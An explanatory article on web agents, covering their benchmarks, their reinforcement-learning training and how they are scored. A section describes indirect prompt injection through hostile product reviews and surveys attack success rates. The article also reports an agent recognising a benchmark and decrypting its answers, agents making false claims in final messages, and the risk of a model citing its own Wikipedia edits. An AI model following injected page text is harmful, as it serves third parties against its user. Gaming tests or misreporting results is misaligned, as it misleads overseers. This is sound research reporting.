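# Web and computer-use agents, their benchmarks, their training by reinforcement learning, and prompt injection

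## What a web agent does and how a page can mislead it

A web agent is an AI system that carries out a task for a user by reading web pages and acting in a browser. It runs searches, follows links, fills in forms and presses buttons. A computer-use agent does the same across a whole desktop, using mouse and keyboard commands and usually working from screenshots. Both are built on a large language model, often one that accepts images as well as text. Ordinary software called a harness gives the model the current page or screen, executes the action the model picks and stops the run after a set number of steps. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists ordering products, making reservations and filling out forms as typical jobs.

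People the user has never met write most of the pages a web agent reads. Because of how the agent works, some of them can change what it does next by writing text on a page.

### One errand in a browser

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products from Amazon and about 12,000 written shopping requests. One request asks for white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high, that are easy to install. A person who took it on needed eight actions, which fall into five steps:

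1. The opening page shows a search box. The shopper searches with the measurements spelled out, and the site returns a list of products.
2. The shopper opens one product, then goes back to the search page.
3. The next query is shorter and gives the size as "66 x 66", since product listings often abbreviate inches, width and height.
4. The shopper opens another product and picks two options, the 66-by-66 size and the white blackout version.
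5. The shopper presses Buy. The attempt ends with a score of 1.0, the maximum.

When an agent shops, the harness puts the request, a record of earlier steps and the current page (the observation) into the model's input. The model writes one action, the harness executes it, and the resulting page goes into the next input. The full sequence of observations and actions is called a trajectory. On this request, the agent that Yao and colleagues trained took only three actions. It searched with one of the measurements wrong, opened a product and bought it without selecting any options, and it scored 0.2.

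Researchers usually write such a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice under incomplete information. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWORLD*, use the tuple $(S, O, A, T, R)$ for desktop tasks, and the same five parts describe a browser:

- $S$, the states: everything that determines what can happen next, including the open page, the basket, the login session and the site's database.
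- $O$, the observations: the part of the state that the harness passes to the model, along with the user's request.
- $A$, the actions: clicking, typing, scrolling, switching tabs, going back, or declaring the task finished.
- $T: S \times A \to S$, the transitions: the site's own code, which turns the current state and an action into the next state.
- $R$, the reward: a number for how well the outcome matches the request, usually zero until the last step.

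"Partially observable" means that the agent can see only part of the state. A list of search results may not show whether a blind comes in the right size, so the agent has to open the item and remember what it found. The model therefore chooses each action based on the whole history $h_t = (x, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$, where $x$ is the user's request, $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action taken at that step. The loop ends when the model declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches a step limit, which Xie and colleagues set at 15 in their experiments.

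Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) can treat the transitions in *WebArena* as deterministic because they host their own copies of several kinds of website and reset them to a fixed starting point. On a live site, the same action can have different results, because the content changes without warning and the site may interrupt the agent with a test meant to keep bots out.

The reward needs an exact definition too, and WebShop's is easy to follow:

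$$r = q \cdot \frac{m_1 + m_2 + p}{k_1 + k_2 + 1}$$

The request lists $k_1$ attributes and $k_2$ options, of which the purchase matches $m_1$ and $m_2$ respectively. The term $p$ is 1 if the price is within the user's limit and 0 otherwise. The factor $q$, which is at most 1, lowers the score when the agent buys the wrong kind of product. If the request is for waterproof, soft-soled sneakers in black and blue for under 90 dollars, a pair that meets everything except the colour scores 3 out of 4, or 0.75. The success rate counts only attempts with $r = 1$.

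### What the model receives and how it points

A harness can present a page in three main ways: as HTML, as an accessibility tree or as a screenshot. The HTML is the code the browser works from. It is the fullest version, but it is long and contains much that is irrelevant to the task. The accessibility tree is a condensed version that browsers produce for assistive technologies. It keeps the elements that matter for displaying the page and gives each one a role (such as link or button), its text and some properties. A screenshot contains only the page's pixels.

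The condensed tree can include more or less detail. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), a paper on training agents to interact for longer, compares a rich version with a simple one. The rich version records, for example, that a button opens a menu, but its extra length makes training harder. *WEBSERV* (2025), which describes an environment for training web agents, notes that the tree's quality depends on how well each site supports accessibility. Screenshots avoid this dependence. According to *WebCanvas* (2024), a benchmark on live websites, they show layout and position and can capture interactive elements that the tree misses.

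The model also has to say where to click. In Zhou and colleagues' environment, every element has a number, so the model only has to choose an element from the list. If the observation lists "[1582] Add to Cart", the action is `click [1582]`. In *EntWorld* (2026), a benchmark of business software, the harness stores the position of each numbered element and looks up where to click. The model can instead give screen coordinates, as in `click(300, 540)`. Coordinates work on anything visible, including a desktop program with a poor accessibility tree or none, but the model must judge the position from the image, which the models that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024 struggled to do. *VisualWebArena* (2024), a benchmark of visual web tasks, draws a numbered box around every clickable element in the screenshot, so a model working from images can still answer with a number.

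### Learning from demonstrations and from attempts

Behaviour cloning trains a model to copy recorded demonstrations. For each recorded page $o$ and the action $a^*$ the person took there, training reduces the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid o)$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model, with adjustable weights $\theta$, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Yao and colleagues collected 1,012 human trajectories for training, which yielded 9,558 examples of a click. The resulting agent succeeded on 29.1% of test requests, compared with 9.6% for a fixed rule that searched for the exact request and bought the first result, and 59.6% for expert humans. People must record the demonstrations, which seldom cover the unusual pages an agent reaches after its own mistakes.

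Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the agent make its own attempts and makes rewarded actions more likely. The basic policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(R_t - V(h_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

$J(\theta)$ is the agent's average total reward with weights $\theta$, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over trajectories $\tau$ that the current policy generates, each with $n$ steps. $R_t$ is the reward collected from step $t$ to the end, and the baseline $V(h_t)$ estimates the reward normally available from that point. The update makes the action at step $t$ more likely if $R_t$ is above $V(h_t)$ and less likely if it is below. Some later methods replace $V$ with the average score of several attempts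 at the same task.

If the only reward comes at the end, $R_t$ is the same at every step. A useless detour in a successful purchase then gets as much credit as the click that found the right product, and this error averages out only over many attempts.

In WebShop, an agent trained by RL from a pre-trained language model, without any imitation learning, scored below the fixed rule. When RL followed imitation learning, it raised the average score from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100, but the success rate slipped from 29.1% to 28.7%. The average trajectory also shrank from 9.4 steps to 4.8, and the agent chose correct options less often. The graded reward probably contributed to this, since a quick purchase of roughly the right product still receives partial credit. These were small models from 2022, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents, but the reward shapes what any agent trained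 by RL learns to do.

Neither training objective, as written, distinguishes the user's words from the page's. The input contains both, and the model learns to act on whatever part of it predicts a demonstrated or rewarded action.

### A hostile review on the page

Suppose the shades are on sale in a shop that displays customer reviews. At step four the agent opens the product page, and the harness copies the page's text, including the reviews, into the model's input. One reviewer has written an instruction for AI shoppers to buy a different product. If the model follows it, the reviewer has changed what the agent buys without tampering with the user's computer, the model or the shop's servers. This is indirect prompt injection, in which a third party places instructions in content that the agent reads and the agent follows them. In direct prompt injection, the attacker's text arrives in the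 user's input.

In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) test agents on WebArena's shop against attackers who control only reviews, ratings and the product information that sellers supply. They point out that an injected review may harm rival sellers, who lose the sale, even when the user ends up with an acceptable purchase.

The name "prompt injection" is older than the indirect form of the attack. Willison (2022) proposed it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples in which text submitted for translation overrode the instruction to translate it. Developers were joining a fixed instruction and a user's input into one prompt string. Willison compared this with SQL injection, in which text typed into a form ends up running as a database command. Parameterised queries protect databases well against SQL injection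 because they pass the user's value separately and handle it only as data. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but in April 2023 he added that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architectures of the time. One OpenAI model already had separate fields for instruction and input, and injections in the input field still worked.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and presented what they describe as its first taxonomy and systematic analysis. The attacker plants instructions where the application is likely to retrieve them, such as on a public web page or in an email. They liken processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools, and found that instructions on a page could affect Bing's browser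 sidebar even when the user couldn't see the text. Their taxonomy sorts attacks by the harm they do, including data theft, fraud and the spread of instructions that copy themselves from one user's assistant to another's.

The comparison holds because a language model receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. The harness assembles this sequence from the developer's instructions, the user's request, the record of earlier steps and the page. It can put markers between these parts, but the markers are only more tokens. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that inputs with different levels of trust share a single memory with no isolation of privileges, so untrusted text can imitate trusted text. In the notation above, the review is part of $o_t$, the request is $x$, and the policy conditions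 on both through $h_t$. Training can make a model less likely to obey the review but does not rule it out, whereas a parameterised query always treats its input as data.

Telling the agent to disregard every instruction on a page would not work either. A shop may require the buyer to choose a size before adding an item to the basket, and an agent that ignored this could not buy the item. The survey by Wang and colleagues calls such tasks context-dependent, because the user has authorized the agent to decide what to do based on what it finds. The agent must tell the shop's legitimate instruction from the reviewer's hostile one, which is difficult when both appear in the same text.

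### Counting successful attacks

The usual measure of prompt injection is the attack success rate, the share of injection attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. The rate means little without a description of the attacker and the number of tries. An attacker who hides an injection in a review gets another try each time an agent reads it. If each try succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others, 100 tries give a 63% chance of at least one success.

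Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. An agent may start to follow an injection and never finish. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a test of injection against web agents, reports starting and finishing separately. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a paper on training models to resist injection, explains that the intermediate rate counts runs in which the injection diverts the agent at any point, while the end-to-end rate counts runs in which the agent completes the injected task.

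Intermediate rates can be far higher than end-to-end rates. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), undefended agents had intermediate rates of up to 52.8% and end-to-end rates of up to 5.6%. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts any diversion as a success, out of caution, and reports rates between 36.1% and 61.1% for ordinary agents on a forum site. These rates are not comparable with the 5.6% end-to-end rate because they count different events.

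*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the attacker's goal was unmet at the start and holds when the run ends, which a program checks by inspecting the website's stored state. Across eight models, agents clicked on injected pop-ups in 52.4% of runs, but the attacker's goal was met in 17.1%. An attacker that learned from its earlier attempts averaged a 20.4% success rate over all attack types, compared with 15.2% for one that chose at random from the available attacks. Two recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, engaged with injected page elements in only 4.1% and 1.9% of runs. Direct injection, through the user's own instruction, still succeeded against them about a third of the time, so resistance through one channel evidently does not carry over to another.

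A low end-to-end rate is less reassuring than it looks, because an agent that often fails its user's tasks will often fail the attacker's too. This protection should fade as agents improve. Evtimov and colleagues also attribute part of the shortfall to the attacks themselves, and call for stronger ones that control the agent more consistently. An unfinished attack can still do damage. When Huang and colleagues tested agents against an adaptive attacker, the agents completed 44.4% of their users' tasks, down from 61.9% on clean pages.

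An attack can also succeed while the agent still completes the user's task, which makes the attack harder to notice. In their study of hostile reviews, Wang and colleagues record separately whether the attacker's goal was met and whether the user's task suffered. Attacks aimed at users succeeded in roughly half of all runs and left the requested task largely intact, so a user who checked only that the shades had been ordered would have seen nothing wrong.

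## WebGPT, trained to browse from human judgements

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, to answer questions by searching and reading the web. The agent could not make purchases because its browser had no command for filling in forms. It wrote paragraphs of explanation, which a formula like WebShop's cannot score. The team therefore paid people to compare answers, trained a second model to predict which answer they would prefer, and used that prediction as the reward.

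### A browser made of text

Most of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations of things. The harness turned every web page into plain text, replaced images with their written descriptions and numbered the links. At each step the model received the question, the text at its current position on the page and a summary of what it had done so far. It had no other memory of earlier steps. It then wrote one command:

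- Search sends a query to Microsoft's Bing and shows the results.
- A link command opens the link with a given number.
- Find moves to the next place on the page where a phrase occurs.
- Scroll moves up or down, and two further commands jump to the top of the page or go back to the previous one.
- Quote saves a passage as a reference, with the page's title and domain.
- End stops the browsing and starts the answer, or skips the answer if the question is nonsensical or controversial.

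Browsing also stopped when the model reached a limit on actions (100 in the main evaluations) or on the total length of its references. The model then saw only the question and its saved passages, and wrote an answer with numbered citations.

One test question asked why people decided that certain words were "bad". The model saved five passages from three websites. Its answer cites two of those passages, both from a Vermont Public Radio page, to support the claims that a word's meaning differs between cultures and that bad words tend to concern things like bodily functions or insults to a group.

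The questions came from Reddit, so their answers were already online. The harness therefore removed search results and links to Reddit and Quora, and blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or the reference answer.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and a reward model

GPT-3 could not produce valid browser commands without examples, so training began with behaviour cloning. Contractors answered questions in a graphical version of the same browser and recorded 6,209 demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes each. The team expected a model trained only on these demonstrations to perform little better than the contractors, so it also collected 21,548 comparisons. In each one, a contractor read two answers to the same question, usually both written by models, and chose the better one. The comparisons took about ten minutes each, or some 3,600 hours in total, more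 than twice the time spent on demonstrations.

A reward model learned to predict these choices. It started as a copy of the cloned model, but instead of producing text it gave a single number, $r(x, y)$, for an answer $y$ (with its references) to a question $x$. The difference between two scores determines the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

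If A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5, the difference is 1 and the probability is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. The probability depends only on the difference, so a score of 2.5 has no meaning by itself.

Training minimised $-z \log P - (1 - z)\log(1 - P)$, where $P$ is the predicted probability and $z$ is 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if the rater chose B and ½ for a tie. The team trained on about 16,000 comparisons and kept the rest for testing. Two contractors who judged the same pair agreed only 73% of the time, which limited how well any such model could do.

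### Why choosing among 64 answers beat reinforcement learning

Nakano and colleagues used the reward model in two ways. One was RL with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a version of the policy gradient that limits how far each update can move the model. The total reward for one attempt was

$$r(x, y) - \beta \sum_k \log \frac{\pi_\theta(w_k \mid c_k)}{\pi_{\text{BC}}(w_k \mid c_k)}$$

where $w_k$ is the $k$-th token the model wrote, $c_k$ is the text before it, $\pi_{\text{BC}}$ is the cloned model and $\beta$ was 0.02. The sum grows as the trained model drifts away from the cloned one. Without this penalty, RL would be freer to find odd answers that the reward model overrates. Browsing is slow, so after each session the harness had the model write 15 more answers from the same references, which roughly doubled what it learned from a given number of sessions.

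The other way was best-of-$n$ selection, also known as rejection sampling. The model makes $n$ separate attempts at a question, the reward model scores the answers, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This method needs no further training, but each question requires $n$ attempts.

Raters preferred the largest cloned model's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary answers 68% of the time, and they preferred the RL model's answers to those same ordinary answers 58% of the time. By the formula above, these preferences correspond to reward gains of about 0.75 and 0.32 points. Doubling the number of demonstrations added about 0.13 points, so if that trend had continued, the team would have needed nearly six doublings to match best-of-64 with demonstrations alone.

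Nakano and colleagues offer several possible explanations for why selecting the best of 64 attempts worked better than RL, but they do not test them separately. Making 64 attempts uses more computation per answer. It also helps on an unpredictable web, because the agent can visit many more sites and the reward model can score the results afterwards. An RL agent gets one attempt and has to choose its searches before seeing what they return. Selection also avoids the careful tuning that RL needs.

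The remaining explanation is errors in the reward model. It had learned mostly from answers by cloned models, with and without selection, so it was probably more reliable on answers of that kind. Best-of-64 only selects among answers that the cloned model wrote. It shifts the distribution of attempts by at most $\ln 64 - 63/64$, or about 3.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), in the divergence that the penalty measures. The RL model had moved about 12 nats by the end of training, and was producing kinds of answers that the reward model had seen less often.

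Combining RL with selection improved little on selection alone. Both methods optimize the same imperfect score, and RL makes a model's attempts more alike, which leaves less to choose from. These results don't show that RL is a poor way to train a browsing agent, because the comparison was between one attempt with RL and the best of 64 with selection. The team found RL somewhat useful when little computation was available for each answer.

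WebGPT's main tests used the 175-billion-parameter behavior-cloned model with best-of-64 sampling and no RL. Raters preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time, counting ties as half. Imitation alone would not normally pass 50%, so the reward model, which was trained on human comparisons, had evidently helped. But the cloned model had 64 attempts at each question while the demonstrator had one, and the raters followed the same instructions as the people who made those comparisons.

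In a second test, new contractors with much shorter instructions compared the model's answers, with citations removed, to the highest-voted answers on Reddit. They preferred the model's answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues put less weight on this result. Many Reddit answers took little effort, and the difference in style may have revealed which answers were the model's.

### What a rater can check from quoted passages

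Raters marked whether each claim in an answer was supported, meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or it was common knowledge. They did not have to check technical answers from scratch, which can take expertise and hours of reading. For the answer about bad words, a rater could read the Vermont Public Radio passage and confirm that it lists bodily functions and insults to groups.

A rater can't tell from the passage whether the radio page is right, or whether the model passed over better sources that contradicted it. Raters scored the trustworthiness of the sources, but they used guidelines that Nakano and colleagues did not expect everyone to accept. Raters also annotated individual claims, but only their final verdict on the two answers was used in training. A model can therefore raise its reward by finding the most convincing passages, whether or not they represent the evidence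 fairly. The team saw early signs of this, as WebGPT tended to accept whatever a question assumed. They suggest debate as one remedy, with models looking for evidence on both sides of a claim.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of the best model's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. That was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. In several cases the model relied on a poor source. For example, when asked whether dreaming of making a wish would make it succeed, it answered that thought can make a wish come true. So a page can mislead such an agent by being wrong, even if it contains no injected instruction. When OpenAI announced the system, it also said that citations make an answer seem authoritative, which can hide basic errors from the user.

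### The risk of live web access

WebGPT used the live web both during and after training. Nakano and colleagues warn that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit as a reliable-looking reference. If the model happened to do this during RL, the higher score would reinforce the behavior, even if no human had demonstrated it.

The WebGPT paper judged the risk from the model itself to be very low, since it could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, and seemed far too weak to find a way around those limits. But the paper argues that as models grow more capable, developers should have to meet a higher burden of proof before giving them web access, even in training, and could use tripwire tests to catch a model that exploits its environment. Agents that shop or make bookings already operate without WebGPT's restriction to searches and links,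 because they have to fill in forms.

### Research agents after 2025

RL added little to WebGPT, but it became central to the research agents that followed. In 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* announced an agent that searches the web for many minutes and writes a report with citations. OpenAI had trained it end to end by RL on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, so the grade for the final answer shaped every search and click before it. WebGPT's RL had also graded whole attempts, but by predicting what raters would like. According to OpenAI's system card, *Deep research*, the newer agent's answers were graded by a model that compared each one with a known correct answer or a written rubric. A persuasive wrong answer earns no credit when the grader has the correct one, although a rubric still leaves room for judgement.

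Selection among several attempts is also still used. MiroMind (2026) says that, after some preparatory training, it trains its MiroThinker agents first to imitate expert steps, then on pairs of better and worse attempts, ranked only by whether the answer was correct, and finally with RL in live environments. When its strongest system answers a question, a verifier compares candidate solutions and can trigger more attempts if the evidence is insufficient. The source is a press release, so the company's claimed gains from each part need independent testing.

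Developers often compare such agents on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in 2025. Human trainers wrote questions whose answers are hard to find but short and easy to check. They also confirmed that leading models of the time could not answer the questions, as InfoQ (2025) reported. People solved 29.2% of the questions and gave up on the rest within two hours, according to *Benchmarking Browsing Agents*. GPT-4o with browsing solved 1.9% and deep research solved 51.5%, according to *BrowseComp*, a blog post on the launch.

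By October 2026 the best systems scored above 90%. Steel.dev, which collects published results, ranks GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra first with 92.2%, from four agents working in parallel. GPT-6 Astra reached 91.5% with a single agent. The highest figure on the page, 93.3%, appears in a note and comes from several Claude Mythos 5 agents working together. A single Mythos 5 agent scored 88.0%. Developers reported most of these scores themselves, using different tools and budgets, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

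BrowseComp grades only the final answer, so an agent gets full marks for an answer it already knew. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study in which MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model, answered 44.5% of the questions without a search tool. When the researchers gave it a search tool but removed the supporting documents from the index, its score fell to 8.0%. The model had evidently been using searches partly to confirm its own guesses, and dropped correct ones when it found no confirmation.

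The search engine also affects an agent's score. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2026) replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents, so every agent searches the same material. GPT-5 scored 55.9% there with a standard keyword search. With a stronger search engine, it scored 70.1% and used fewer searches.

BrowseComp's answers have also leaked into papers and blog posts that an agent may find while browsing. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted the answers. WebGPT's filter for shared wording would not have caught an encrypted copy.

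## Mind2Web, from recorded clicks to live websites

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) recorded people carrying out tasks on real websites, then tested whether a model would take the same action at each step. The newer BrowseComp grades only the final answer.

### Recorded tasks on saved pages

The dataset has 2,350 tasks on 137 websites, most of which are in English and popular in the United States. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, proposed the tasks and demonstrated them in a browser that logged each action. They described only the goal of each task, so the agent has to work out the steps. The researchers then checked every recording, removed stray steps and discarded 61 tasks.

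Each action pairs a page element with an operation (click, type or select an option). The average task takes 7.3 actions. The tool also saved the page at every step, so researchers can test a model without visiting the site. The model receives the task, the saved page and the person's previous actions, and has to predict the person's next action.

Deng and colleagues wanted agents that would work on any website. They trained on 1,009 tasks and split the rest into three test sets. The scores below are for their best model.

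| Test set | What is new to the model | Tasks | Step success | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Task | Only the task | 252 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Cross-Website | The website, though not its field | 177 | 38.9% | 5.1% |
| Cross-Domain | The whole field (information or services) | 912 | 39.6% | 2.9% |

The model's step success was about 13 points lower on unfamiliar websites, with no further drop when the websites also came from an unfamiliar field. Deng and colleagues infer that the difficulty comes mainly from differences in how sites are built, and much less from their subject matter.

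### A small model shortlists and a larger one chooses

The average page in the dataset has 1,135 elements, which was too much to feed to a large model in 2023. The team's baseline agent, MindAct, therefore works in two stages, after simple rules have cut the page to about 580 elements:

1. DeBERTa, a small language model with 86 million parameters, scores every remaining element for how well it fits the task and the earlier actions. The top 50 go forward.
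2. A larger model sees these candidates in groups of five, with some of the surrounding page and a "none of these" option. Its picks form new groups, and the rounds continue until one element is left or the model has rejected them all. It also writes the operation and any text to enter.

The multiple-choice format more than doubled accuracy on the Cross-Task set. A version of Google's Flan-T5 model that wrote out its target directly found the right element 20.2% of the time, while a model of the same size choosing from the shortlist found it 43.6% of the time. But the shortlist also limits accuracy, because the right element was missing from the top 50 about 11% of the time and the larger model could not choose an element that wasn't listed.

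GPT-4, prompted with three worked examples rather than trained on the dataset, picked the right element 41.6% of the time on a sample of 50 tasks. GPT-3.5 was right about 20% of the time. GPT-3.5 tended to choose "none of these", with the explanation that the task could not be finished on the current page, which is true of almost every page in a task with several steps.

### Nine correct steps out of ten

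Mind2Web's main measures are:

- Element accuracy is the share of steps at which the model picks an acceptable element.
- Step success is the share of steps at which both the element and the operation are right, including any typed text.
- Task success is the share of tasks in which every step succeeds.

Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if step $j$ of task $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. For $N$ tasks, where task $i$ has $n_i$ steps,

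$$\text{step success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{task success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{j=1}^{n_i} s_{ij}$$

A task fails if any one step fails. Suppose every task has ten steps and an agent always gets exactly nine of them right, so its step success rate is 90% but it completes no tasks. If each step instead has an independent 90% chance of success, the agent completes $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of its tasks. It would need about 93% per step to complete half of them.

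At 52% per step, the same calculation puts the chance of completing a task of average length below 1%. The best model completed 5.2% of the Cross-Task set, or 13 tasks, presumably because some tasks are short or easy. A smaller version had a slightly lower step success rate (50.3%) but completed 18 tasks. These counts are too small to be strong evidence that either model is better.

### The trouble with a single recorded path

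Deng and colleagues acknowledged that many tasks have several valid routes and that their scoring can count a correct one as a failure. For example, if the worker who recorded a task on a travel site typed the destination before picking the date, an agent that picks the date first fails that step, and therefore the whole task, even though the order doesn't affect the search.

Mind2Web's scoring accepted some equivalent elements on the same page, but not all. *ScribeAgent* (2024), which trained an agent on records of real workflows, found that the scoring still rejected some elements that sat deeper in the page's code and did the same thing as the accepted ones. The agent also clicked on a text box before typing in it, where Mind2Web's correct answer was to type straight away.

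The agent also never sees the result of its own mistake. After a wrong click, the next test step shows the page the human worker reached, with the worker's correct actions as the history. Step success therefore overstates how well an agent that recovers badly would do, because the test puts it back on course after each error. Task success is too harsh on an agent that would have noticed its error and gone back, since it gets no chance to do so.

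Researchers still report scores on saved pages, which take few resources to use and are the same for everyone. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) reports a baseline of 33.8% element accuracy and 9.5% task completion for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

An agent can choose its own sequence of actions only if the website responds to them. Researchers can host working copies of a few sites, as WebArena and VisualWebArena do, or run the agent on the live web.

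### Three hundred tasks on live sites

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested agents on live websites. They first checked 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated recordings. Their new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 sites, leaving out sites with strong bot protection. 225 of the tasks come from Mind2Web or a later live version of it, some of them rewritten, and 75 are new. They graded difficulty by the number of steps a person needs. The 83 easy tasks take up to five steps, the 143 medium ones take six to ten, and the 74 hard ones take at least eleven.

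Developers were already reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a live test of 643 tasks on 15 websites. Xue and colleagues doubted these figures and built a deliberately crude agent that ran one Google search, opened a result and looked for the answer. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web and about 3% of the hard tasks there. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), a standardised version of WebVoyager with human scoring, later reported a 68.6% success rate for OpenAI's browser agent Operator, ranging from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com.

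Xue and colleagues then ran six agents on the new tasks. They started each run on the specified website and instructed the agent in the prompt not to use Google Search. At least two people judged every trajectory, and a third settled disagreements. Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four were SeeAct at 30.7%, Browser Use at 30.0%, Claude Computer Use 3.5 at 29.0% and Agent-E at 28.0%.

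SeeAct's score was surprising because the agent dates from early 2024 and is simpler than the ones it matched. Only eight tasks separate the four agents, so their order means little. According to Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E all ran on the same model, GPT-4o. Their similar scores are therefore good evidence that newer harnesses had added little to a given model. Claude's rise from 29.0% to 56.3% between versions suggests that the models themselves were still improving.

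Longer tasks remained much harder. Claude 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks and 32.4% of the hard ones. Operator made 57.7% of its errors when filtering and sorting, and it often missed or misapplied a number or date range in the request. It explored sites more than the other agents and took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed.

### How the model judge decides

Human scoring is slow, so Xue and colleagues also built WebJudge, which uses a language model as the evaluator:

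1. The model reads the task and lists what a successful attempt must satisfy, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps the ones that reach a threshold.
3. It reads the task, the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions, and returns success or failure.

Some earlier judges received only the last screenshot, so they couldn't assess the steps before it. Others received every screenshot, often more than 100 for Operator, which overloaded the model on long runs. WebJudge also ignores the agent's closing message, because agents made false claims there that other judges accepted. The human annotators likewise worked from the actions and screenshots. An agent could therefore open the right page, tell the user the wrong price and still pass.

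Running on OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with human evaluators on 85.7% of attempts, and its success rates differed from theirs by 3.8 points on average. Running on GPT-4o, it put Operator's success rate at 71.8%, more than ten points above the human evaluators' figure. OSU NLP, the Ohio State University group that maintains the benchmark, asks entrants to use o4-mini.

The gap between success rates is smaller than the share of wrong verdicts because errors in opposite directions cancel out. *StructAgent* (2026), which presents a harness for long tasks, checked a similar judge against 150 human labels. The judge marked 7 failed attempts as successes and 14 successful attempts as failures. That makes 21 wrong verdicts, or 14%, but the success rate was off by only $(14 - 7)/150$, or 4.7 percentage points.

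*WebRetriever* (2026) introduces a judge called NavEval that may be more accurate. It also inspects the requests a page sends to its server, so it can confirm that a filter took effect. Its verdicts matched human judgments on 97.0% of attempts by three of the older agents, compared with 87.0% for WebJudge on o4-mini. NavEval's designers ran this comparison themselves and used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the design.

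### Scores above 90% in 2026

The highest scores from outside reviewers are now close to the maximum. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* lists Hark's Handoff agent at 97.67% and Yutori's Navigator n1.5 at 97.3%, a difference of one task. Careerflow is the benchmark's official partner for human evaluation and has several trained reviewers judge each trajectory. However, developers run their own agents, choose what to submit and pay $3,500 for a review of the full set.

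OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (2026) claims 92.8% for the model using only screenshots, compared with 70.9% for the agent mode of the company's Atlas browser. Browser Use claims 97.0% for its cloud agent, as scored by a judge it built. Steel.dev warns against comparing the 92.8% and 97.0% figures because the judges differ.

Princeton's leaderboard team ran the agents itself, but only with older models. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the team tested 12 models in two harnesses, and the best result was 42.3%, from GPT-5 in SeeAct. The same model scored 32.0% in Browser Use, so the harness alone made a difference of about ten points. According to the project's results page, *Online Mind2Web*, the team has stopped adding new models, so there is no comparable outside run for the scores above 90%.

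The choice of evaluator can even reverse a ranking. Yutori tested an earlier version of Navigator alongside three rivals and published both human and WebJudge scores, which Steel.dev collected:

| Agent | Human reviewers | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator n1 | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

WebJudge ranked Claude 4.5 second, but people ranked it last. Three of the four gaps between human and WebJudge scores are also far larger than the 3.8-point average from 2025. A judge that disagrees with people on about 14% of attempts can't rank agents that fail 3% of their tasks.

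### Changing sites and blocked agents

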